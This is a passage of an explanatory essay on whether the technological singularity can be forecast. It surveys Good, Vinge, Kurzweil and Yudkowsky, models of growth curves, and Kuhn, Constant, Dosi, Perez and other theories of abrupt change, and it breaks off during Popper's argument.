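# Can the technological singularity be forecast in its timing and form?

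## What the technological singularity is and what forecasting it would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technological change is too fast or too strange for people to predict from earlier experience. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the transition by helping to build better AI. Accounts differ considerably on other points, including whether the singularity is a moment or a longer period. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) allows for both, describing it as "an event or phase" that radically changes human civilization.

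Forecasting the singularity means predicting both its timing and its form. Its timing is the date when the transition starts, or when technology crosses some stated threshold. Its form is what the transition is like, including how steeply progress climbs and what sort of world results. It is possible to know one without the other. People could know roughly when a superhuman machine will arrive but not what follows, or have a good theory of how an AI feedback loop behaves without knowing when the loop will start.

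### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. His paraphrase is a single sentence that gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

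The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. (Writers today often use his phrase for something easier to measure. Chan and colleagues, whose definition *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adopts, mean AI-driven progress so quick that years of advances happen within months.)

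Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the idea. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and first used the term in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In physics, a singularity is where the known laws break down. In the same interview, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected an unknowable future, but Vinge specifically attributed it to technology creating something smarter than humans.

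Vinge gave his fullest statement of the idea in a 1993 talk for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quotes Good and credits him with the essence of the runaway. Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers could reach it on their own, large networks could "wake up", people could reach it through very close links with computers, or biological improvements to the brain could produce it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, later brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described the singularity, in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, as "a future period" of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he dated it from long-run curves of technological progress.

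### Three claims under one name

Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did not all describe the same thing. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas of the singularity into three schools. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found that the main groupings were the same three. The schools differ in what they imply can be forecast.

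Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create further technology. The strong version adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive, including human-level AI. If the strong version is right, timing is relatively easy to forecast, and the same extrapolation also gives the shape of the curve.

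Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is about minds more than rates of progress. It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once something cleverer takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as good. But this doesn't rule out forecasting the date, and Vinge was willing to give one based on the steady improvement in computer hardware.

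I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view, which centers on feedback. The strong version compares this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction: if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Such a theory describes the condition for an explosion and the form it would take, but not its date. The condition could be met next year or next century, and a smooth trend beforehand is weak evidence of when.

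Yudkowsky wrote that the moderate versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. They would contradict the event-horizon school by predicting anything about that period, and the intelligence-explosion school by assuming that progress keeps its old pace once smarter minds are driving it.

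The relevant evidence also depends on which school is meant. Long historical series can be used to test accelerating change, because that process is supposed to be under way already. Sandberg thought that such data could probably not be used to support or dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. This seems right, and it severely limits the evidence for forecasting either one. Two thousand years of population figures, for example, contain almost no information about machines that design their successors.

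### Four kinds of growth

Arguments about the singularity often concern the kind of curve that progress follows. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. Super-exponential growth outpaces every exponential, which means its doubling time keeps shrinking. In the hyperbolic case, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, called the blow-up date.

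In every column of the table, an index of technological capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years. The double exponential, whose exponent grows exponentially, represents super-exponential growth that stays finite at every date.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
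| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 15 | 4 | 8 | 128 | no value |

The hyperbolic column is 10/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the year. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and all the rest happen before year 10. A forecaster in year 5 has only the record so far, in which the double exponential and the hyperbola stay within a third of one per cent of each other. Hardly any real measure of technology is precise enough to tell them apart. Yet in year 10 the double exponential will reach 8, while the hyperbola will have no value.

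One equation in Sandberg covers most of these cases: *X*′ = *gX*^φ. The growth rate of *X* is a constant *g* times *X* raised to the power φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth depends on the current size of *X*. Growth is linear when φ is 0 and exponential when φ is 1. Any φ above 1 gives a blow-up date, and φ is 2 for the hyperbola in the table. The double exponential has feedback a little stronger than at φ = 1 but weaker than at any higher φ.

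A blow-up date in a growth model means that something missing from the model has to become important before then, not that anything will become infinite on that day. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings but remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He draws a comparison with theories of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's equations both contain singularities, and physicists conclude that the theories stop applying there but go on using them everywhere else. Similarly, a growth model with a blow-up date may fit both the past and the near future well.

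A growth trend may break down long before its blow-up date, when the fitted curve becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population and got a blow-up date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Population had stopped following the curve by about 1970, more than half a century earlier. A blow-up date is better read as a limit on how long a trend can last than as an estimate of when it will end.

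### What "form" includes

The shape of the curve is only one part of a transition's form, and a transition can look sudden without a steep curve. Sandberg discusses a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. People are bad at distinguishing between levels of machine intelligence far below their own, so they notice almost no progress for a long time. Machines then seem to leap ahead when they cross the narrow range of human ability.

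How long the transition would take is a separate question. Sandberg distinguishes transitions on the timescales of computation, hardware development, human lives and history, a range of perhaps hours to centuries. Vinge allowed for "the blink of an eye" and pointed to a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, used standard economic tools to estimate that the shift from an economy dominated by people to one dominated by machines would take a few years. The duration also depends on the scope considered, since a transition may be confined to one laboratory or spread over the whole economy. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even a rapid explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life.

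Two forecasters could agree on when growth starts and how steep it is, and still disagree about whether progress levels off slightly or enormously above human ability. Growth that feeds on itself but faces a ceiling follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears the ceiling. Material growth seems certain to have some ceiling. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. But that limit is too remote to constrain forecasts for this century.

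The last thing to forecast is the world after the singularity, which the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for the months after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. But in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the economy doubles in months instead of years, and human wages fall along with the price of computers once machines can substitute for workers. Whether or not the model is right, it shows that one can make a definite forecast about wages after the singularity without claiming to know what superhuman minds will think about.

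### Forecasting, recognising and dating

A forecast here means a dated or probabilistic statement made before the transition begins. The most famous one is in Vinge's 1993 talk. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. A forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving, so Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

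A testable forecast needs a defined event, a window and a probability. Vinge gives a clear window. The event did not occur before it opened, and at the end of 2026 four years remain before it closes. He defines the event more loosely. It is the creation of superhuman intelligence, rather than the upheaval he expected shortly afterwards, and his four routes to it include people working closely with computers. He thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the day. A generous judge could count that as fulfilling the forecast, while a strict one could require a machine that beats everybody at everything. Vinge also gives no probability, saying only that he would be "surprised" if the event fell outside the window. If he meant a 10 per cent chance, a miss would be ordinary bad luck, but if he meant 1 per cent, it would count heavily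 against his method.

Good's older forecast does better on this score, since "more probable than not" means a probability above one half. The forecast missed, but a single miss at little better than even odds shows very little about Good's judgement. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. A singularity happens at most once, so anyone checking a forecaster before the event has to look at their record on smaller questions or at dated milestones along the way. Vinge gave one such milestone when he wrote that, if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

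Recognising the transition while it is under way is a different skill. Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. Success would mean distinguishing real acceleration from the ordinary growth before it, early enough to be useful and without repeated false alarms. The observer also needs to fix a criterion beforehand. Without one, public commentators in 2025 and 2026 disagreed about whether the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", as Fortune (2025) reported, and said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Axios took a middle position in August, reporting that parts of the self-improvement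 loop were emerging but that people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, made the fullest case for recognition in a speech to the International Monetary Fund in October 2026. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the singularity as AI drastically speeding up overall scientific and technical progress, and said that the year had brought convincing evidence of its start. He cited AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and the output of Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These changes are large, but his definition concerns the overall rate of progress, which a list of discoveries does not measure. Clark's singularity also would not satisfy Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential.

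Recognizing a singularity afterwards should be the easiest of these tasks, because the whole curve is then available. It succeeds if independent records put the break at about the same date and growth does not return to its old path. But the answer still depends on the definition. Some writers have used "singularity" for the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration, and nobody can confirm that point until the slowdown has set in. D. J. LePoire applied this idea to the history of physics by charting how quickly researchers had completed each subfield, from optics to quantum mechanics. The midpoint of his curve was 1925, so by that definition, as Sandberg observed, the singularity in physics has already passed.

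## Paradigm shifts and other theories of abrupt change

LePoire drew the history of physics as one smooth curve. Thomas Kuhn, who trained as a physicist and became a historian of science, saw the same history as long settled periods broken by revolutions. He called such a revolution a paradigm shift, in which one framework of scientific problems, methods and standards replaces another. Writers on the singularity often borrow the phrase. Kurzweil applies it loosely to almost any new way of doing a job, such as using transistors instead of vacuum tubes. If a singularity would resemble a scientific revolution, knowing how scientific revolutions happen should help in forecasting it.

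### Kuhn's cycle

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, defined a paradigm as a widely recognized scientific achievement that for a time gives a research community its model problems and solutions. Once a field has a paradigm, its members practise what he called normal science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn compared researchers to chess players trying out moves, whose failures reflect on them and not on the rules of chess.

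Sooner or later somebody gets a result that the paradigm gave no reason to expect, which Kuhn called an anomaly. Anomalies are easy to miss. Kuhn described an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people for a fraction of a second. A few of the cards were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently identified these trick cards as ordinary ones. With longer exposures they grew uneasy, and then most suddenly saw what was wrong. But even at forty times the exposure needed for normal cards, people misidentified more than 10 per cent of the trick ones.

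Further work resolves most anomalies. If one seems important and the best people in the field repeatedly fail to resolve it, a crisis begins. Researchers patch the paradigm in incompatible ways until few of them agree on what it is. They argue about fundamentals, take up philosophy, and try experiments just to see what will happen. A few months before Werner Heisenberg pointed the way to a new quantum theory, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

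A revolution follows if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn insisted that scientists abandon a failed paradigm only when they have another to adopt, since they could not do research without one. The new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems by then, so its first supporters adopt it in the hope that it will solve more. Normal science resumes on the new basis after they have converted or outlived the rest of the field.

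### How chemists gave up phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and released as they burned. The theory suited wood, which loses weight when it burns. Some metals gain weight when roasted, and a few Islamic chemists had known this long before, but most chemists saw it as an isolated curiosity. Chemists at the time did not always treat weight as a measure of how much matter a body held.

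As chemists began to use the balance routinely and to capture the gases from their reactions, they found more and more substances that gained weight when heated, which made the problem hard to ignore. They also came to believe, because of Newton's theory of gravity, that extra weight had to mean extra matter. Then Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) was distinct from ordinary air, and his successors produced many other gases that phlogiston theory could not explain consistently. Its defenders adjusted the theory, suggesting that phlogiston might have negative weight or that particles of fire might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases.

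In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy, recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere, though he did not yet know which part. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist who believed in phlogiston, collected the gas, now called oxygen, in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was common air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier also mistook it at first for a purer form of ordinary air.

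Both men had trusted a standard test. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Common air left one volume, and oxygen left nearly the same. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. The original test could identify air reliably only if no gas like oxygen existed. Measures designed for ordinary growth could similarly fail to identify a singularity.

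By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that oxygen was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and he built a new theory of combustion on it. Most of his contemporaries decided within a decade that his theory fitted the facts better, but Priestley never accepted it.

Even in hindsight, nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered. Kuhn dated the discovery to between 1774 and 1777 or shortly afterwards, and thought any more exact date arbitrary. To discover a new kind of thing, people have to establish both that it exists and what it is, and this takes time. A singularity would be hard to date for the same reason, and probably harder. Observers could agree that something unusual was happening to the pace of research years before they agreed on what it was.

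### Incommensurability and invisible revolutions

Kuhn called successive paradigms, such as those of Priestley and Lavoisier, incommensurable, a term from mathematics for quantities with no common measure. Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, and they use the same words in different senses. Kuhn thought that in some areas they also see different things when they look at the same object.

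His clearest example is a dispute between two French chemists at the end of the eighteenth century. Joseph Proust held that substances always combine in fixed proportions, and Claude Berthollet disagreed. Both had impressive evidence, but neither could refute the other by experiment because Berthollet counted substances such as salt water and glass as compounds, while Proust counted them as mixtures. The dispute ended after chemists accepted John Dalton's atomic theory and made fixed proportions part of the definition of a compound.

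A paradigm shift can also bring losses. Phlogiston theory had explained why metals resemble one another, but for much of the nineteenth century Lavoisier's successors had no answer to that question and discouraged people from asking it. Counting solved problems therefore will not settle which paradigm is better, because their supporters disagree about which problems to include.

Critics including the philosophers Karl Popper and Dudley Shapere objected that this made science relativistic, because if theories share no common measure, the choice between them looks like a matter of taste. Kuhn replied in a 1969 postscript that scientists on either side of a revolution can still partly communicate and can learn to translate each other's language. He also thought an uncommitted observer could reliably tell a later theory from an earlier one by criteria such as the accuracy of its predictions and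 the number of problems it solved. Kuhn thereby conceded that outsiders can detect progress across a revolution even when the scientists on either side misunderstand each other.

Critics also found the book vague. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm", and Kuhn admitted that two quite different meanings would remain after any revision. Historians have since spent decades studying laboratories, instruments and teaching in detail, and much of their research undermines his picture of a single dominant paradigm and a sudden rupture. The historical criticism matters most for forecasting because, if breaks in science look sharp mainly from a distance, a forecaster may be trying to date an event with no clear beginning or end.

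Kuhn devoted a chapter to why people fail to notice scientific revolutions. After each one, authors rewrite the textbooks and keep only the parts of earlier work that read as contributions to present-day problems. Newton credited Galileo with a law about the constant force of gravity, though Galileo's discussion of falling bodies hardly mentions forces. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory, and all of them make it seem that he was interested early on in problems he took up only when he was close to solving them. Students who learn from such sources see science as a steady accumulation of facts. To detect the revolutions that textbooks obscure, Kuhn suggested looking for shifts in which papers scientists cite. Later researchers turned this idea into statistical measures.

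If he was right, people living after a singularity might not see one in their past either, because they would have grown up with its results and with a history written as if it led up to their own time.

### What a crisis can predict

In the cases Kuhn studied, a crisis preceded the new theory. From about 1890, physicists struggled to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. The crisis over phlogiston was similarly short. Kuhn generalized that normal problem-solving broke down no more than a decade or two before the new theory, except with Copernicus, whose predecessors had complained about Ptolemy's astronomy for centuries. A forecaster might infer that a revolution will come within twenty years of a field falling into crisis.

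But Kuhn picked his cases because revolutions had occurred in them. To forecast revolutions from crises, one would also need to know how many crises ended without a revolution, and he offered no count. He did write that normal science sometimes solves the problem after all, and that scientists sometimes give up and leave it to a later generation with better tools. Serious anomalies can also persist without causing a crisis. For sixty years Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law did not need changing and that earlier mathematicians had applied it wrongly.

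Mercury's orbit shows that an anomaly's persistence reveals little about whether a theory is wrong. The orbit also departed slightly from Newton's predictions, and astronomers knew this and set it aside. In this case the theory was wrong, and general relativity removed the discrepancy, but the discrepancy had played no part in the crisis that produced relativity. Even if both anomalies had been known in 1750, an astronomer could not have told which one required new physics.

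The warning can also come late. Lavoisier wrote his sealed note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight gain, before the full extent of the crisis was apparent. Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the trouble in optics was barely noticeable. In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn retreated from the claim that crisis always comes first. He called crisis only the "usual prelude" and said that a new instrument from one field could set off a crisis in another.

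Predicting the content of a revolution is harder still. During a crisis there are many new theories and no agreed way to choose among them. Sometimes the anomalies provide a clue. Einstein recalled that he could see how several of them were related before he had a replacement for classical mechanics. But Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun some eighteen centuries before Copernicus did. Astronomers had no good reason to adopt his theory then, because the earth-centred system was not yet in crisis, and nobody could have identified it as the next paradigm.

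### Is the singularity a paradigm shift?

By most definitions, the singularity changes the speed of progress, while a paradigm shift changes the framework within which progress happens. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and AI-generated science, distinguishes the two by the questions a research community asks. If the questions stay the same and only the ranking of research traditions changes, that is still normal science. A revolution brings new questions and a new vocabulary. By this test, much of the mathematics that Clark cited as evidence for the singularity counts as extraordinarily productive normal science, since mathematicians had posed the problems long before AI solved them.

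Rapid progress and paradigm shifts can therefore occur separately. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI could bring a flood of incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, because developers optimize their systems to work within existing frameworks. The paper suggests testing whether an AI given all the scientific data available up to 1905 can discover special relativity. An AI that failed this test but could do a century of ordinary research in a year would satisfy Clark's definition of the singularity without producing a Kuhnian revolution. Conversely, Copernicus started one of the greatest revolutions in science, but it made few converts for almost a century after his death.

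Paradigm shifts were slow because people had to be persuaded. Kuhn held that in a choice between paradigms there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community, and he quoted the physicist Max Planck's view that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, if an AI system can design a better one, the successor will be more capable whether or not sceptics believe in it. Persuasion does not drive this feedback, but it may affect the timing, because people still have to be willing to pay for the computers and let the systems run.

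Vinge's version of the singularity resembles incommensurability more closely, since both concern a future that people cannot describe in their present terms. But Kuhn's barrier works in both directions, and effort can overcome some of it. Priestley could have learned Lavoisier's chemistry, and historians today learn Priestley's. Vinge's barrier is a difference in ability, which no amount of effort would remove. There may be no barrier to describing the rate of progress, however. If an economy doubles in fifteen years before the transition and in six months after it, one can compare the two figures directly, as long as statisticians are still measuring roughly the same thing.

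Scientific revolutions happen often. Kuhn said that one might involve fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed by everyone else. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes several in the short history of AI research, including one that came about because researchers found it so hard to get experts' knowledge into a machine by hand. Because these revolutions recur, a forecaster can at least ask how often they happen, whereas a singularity in Vinge's sense happens only once and so has no frequency.

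Some people have tried to combine the two ideas by treating the singularity as the limit of a series of revolutions. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in his paper *2006* (2007) that the great turning points of the past 40,000 years have come at intervals that halve each time, and that the series converges around 2040. On his scale, the last decade before 2040 would contain far more unpredictable revolutions than all the earlier millennia. This gives a date and a rough shape, but it depends heavily on which events count as great turning points, and including Kuhn's revolutions of twenty-five people would break the pattern.

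A better argument for the analogy is that AI may change how people do science as well as how fast. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for research, suggests that language models could catalyze a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. They cast doubt on the assumption that one person's understanding, creativity and judgement are central to discovery, and they might alter what scientists regard as a meaningful question. This is plausible, and Kuhn's term requires such a change of standards. But this revolution in scientific practice need not involve runaway growth.

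One objection to the analogy is that the word "paradigm" can mislead when borrowed for other fields. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) criticizes its use in computing because Kuhn's mature sciences have a single dominant paradigm at a time. Programmers use several styles side by side, and most technologies also have several approaches in use at once.

The more serious objection is that an intelligence explosion would have a different cause from Kuhn's revolutions, which usually begin when the old framework stops working and people look for another. In Good's argument, the trigger is a machine that designs machines well, and AI research need not be in trouble beforehand. A forecaster who waited for signs of crisis could miss it completely. Kuhn's theory is therefore less useful for estimating when a singularity might come than for thinking about how people would recognize one,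 where his account of blurred dates and missed anomalies applies fairly directly.

### Failures that engineers can see coming

Historians and economists have adapted Kuhn's ideas to technology, where abrupt changes are sometimes easier to foresee than in science. In *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, the historian of technology Edward Constant (1980) studied how the jet engine replaced the propeller and introduced the idea of a presumptive anomaly. This arises when science shows that a technology that works well today will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better. Engineers presume the failure from theory, before anything has gone wrong.

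Propellers become less useful as aircraft fly faster. *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) explains that a propeller loses efficiency rapidly once its tips move faster than sound. Each tip moves forward with the aircraft and around with the blade. These motions are at right angles, so the tip's total speed is √(*v*² + *u*²), where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *u* is the tip's speed around the hub. Sound travels at about 300 metres per second at cruising height. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second, the tips can rotate at up to 283 metres per second before they reach the speed of sound. That maximum falls to 224 when the aircraft flies at 200 metres per second, and to 166 when it flies at 250.

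Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed his first jet patent in 1930, when propeller aircraft were still improving quickly. By the late 1930s six teams in three countries were working on jets. They knew from the anomaly roughly where the old technology would fail. This allowed a conditional forecast of timing, that the propeller would need a replacement when aircraft approached a certain speed, which is more than a Kuhnian crisis offers. The engineers also had a fair idea of the replacement, because aerodynamics indicated that compressors and turbines could be made efficient enough for a new kind of engine.

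A presumptive anomaly helps only people who are prepared to take it seriously while the existing technology still performs well. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, failed to develop jet propulsion even though the relevant science was public. *Missed Opportunities* (Negrel, 1989) attributes this largely to the agency's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology.

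The switch from propellers to jets hardly shows in the speed records. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. It found only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, made by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, long after the first jets. So a complete change in how a machine works need not interrupt the trend in its performance. Someone watching only the trend could have forecast airspeed reasonably well without knowing that jets would replace propellers.

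The presumption can also be too strong. The efficiency limit applied to the propellers of the day, and engineers later overcame part of it. Between 1976 and 1987 NASA, the successor to NACA, developed an advanced turboprop whose progress "seemed to foreshadow its future dominance of commercial flight". Such designs could reach about 80 per cent efficiency at eight-tenths of the speed of sound. But airlines stayed with jets, so this second forecast, of turboprop dominance, failed for reasons that had little to do with aerodynamics.

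Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the form of a presumptive anomaly because it claims on theoretical grounds that a different kind of designer would far outperform the present one. But it has no established science to calculate with, and nobody has an equation for intelligence comparable to the tip-speed formula for propellers, so the argument gives no threshold to watch for.

### Technological paradigms, dominant designs and long waves

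The economist Giovanni Dosi borrowed Kuhn's vocabulary more directly in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). For Dosi, a technological paradigm is a pattern for solving a selected set of technical problems using particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers working within it improve their products along a trajectory, a path of trade-offs between qualities such as speed and cost. His main case was the semiconductor industry.

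Dosi's theory explains why extrapolation often works. As long as a paradigm lasts, engineers concentrate on the same few measures of performance, and progress on them is fairly regular. This concentration also makes engineers overlook other possibilities, so the trend gives little warning that a new paradigm is coming. Dosi also doubted that people could reliably compare competing paths in advance. Markets, governments and chance all help to select the winner. Singularity forecasters can therefore treat a trend in AI capabilities as good evidence about next year if developers keep building the same kind of system.

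In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), management researchers Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman traced the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries over many decades and found a repeating cycle. A breakthrough greatly improves on the best existing performance. Rival versions then compete during an "era of ferment" until one dominant design wins most of the market, and companies refine that design until the next breakthrough. The ferment tends to last longer when the new technology makes existing skills obsolete.

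This gives the order of events, but not the date of the next breakthrough or which design will become dominant. The dominant design was almost never the breakthrough in its original form. Anderson and Tushman counted a design as dominant only after it had held more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years, so nobody can confirm one until years after it has taken over. AI might never have a dominant design by this definition. If each new kind of system displaced the last within four years, the industry would stay in ferment indefinitely.

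In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the innovation economist Carlota Perez divided modern economic history into five revolutions and dated each from a symbolic event: Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the *Rocket* locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each revolution begins with a period of installation, when investors put large sums into the new industries and usually inflate a bubble. A crash and a difficult adjustment follow, and then a period of deployment, when the technology spreads through the whole economy.

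If her pattern holds, people in the middle of a revolution can tell roughly what comes next, including the crash, but the start of the next revolution is much less certain. Her gaps are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, and adding the shortest and longest to 1971 gives a window from 2004 to 2034. Even this window overstates the method's precision, because there are only four gaps and she chose the starting events in hindsight. The gaps also show no tendency to shrink, which counts against Schmidhuber's halving intervals and, more weakly, against the idea that industrial revolutions are speeding up towards a singularity.

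### Punctuated equilibrium

Biologists have also debated sudden change. In *Punctuated equilibria* (1972), the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species in the fossil record change little for millions of years, and that new ones usually arise in comparatively short bursts. They proposed that a small population becomes isolated at the edge of the species' range, changes quickly there, and later spreads, so the fossils of the main population show a sudden replacement with no intermediate stages.

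Punctuated equilibrium clearly resembles Kuhn's account of science, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes his revolutions as punctuating periods of stasis. Late in his career, Kuhn moved to an explicitly evolutionary philosophy of science. Punctuated equilibrium is of very little help in forecasting, though, because it describes the typical form of change but leaves the date and direction open. It has no equivalent of Kuhn's crisis, or of the measurable approach to a threshold that scientists look for when a lake or a climate may be nearing a tipping point.

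Punctuated equilibrium is more helpful for understanding what "sudden" means. Because a single layer of rock can represent tens of thousands of years, a burst of evolution that looks instantaneous in the fossil record may have been too slow for the animals living through it to notice. Likewise, a transition that future economic historians date to a single decade could feel gradual from month to month. An intelligence explosion that at first stays inside a few AI companies would also resemble the isolated populations in which the theory says new species evolve.

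The table sets out how much an observer could know before the break on each account.

| Account | What changes abruptly | What people can foresee | What they learn only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | A science's problems, methods and standards | Raised chance of change during a crisis | Whether a revolution follows, when, and with what content |
| Constant | The working principle of a technology | Conditions under which the old technology will fail; sometimes its replacement | Who will act, and how far engineers can stretch the old limit |
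| Dosi | The pattern for solving technical problems | Direction of progress while the pattern lasts | The next pattern |
| Anderson and Tushman | Best performance in an industry | Order of stages after a breakthrough | Date of the breakthrough; the winning design |
| Perez | The leading industries of the economy | Phases of a revolution already under way | Start of the next revolution |
| Eldredge and Gould | The species present in the fossil record | Long stability with short bursts | Date and direction of each burst |

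## Arguments that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

Theories of abrupt change mostly do not predict what the next break will contain. Some philosophers have argued that logic rules out such predictions, so better data would not help. If they are right, some forecasts of the singularity are impossible in principle, because a singularity would involve people or machines learning a great deal that nobody knows now.

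### Popper's argument

Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws that make its course predictable. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the argument in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the course of history. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

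Few people would dispute the first premise, which McDonough illustrates with antibiotics. McDonough's example for the step to the conclusion is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know how much farmers would later improve their yields. Malthus's failure shows that new knowledge can ruin a forecast, but not that it always does.

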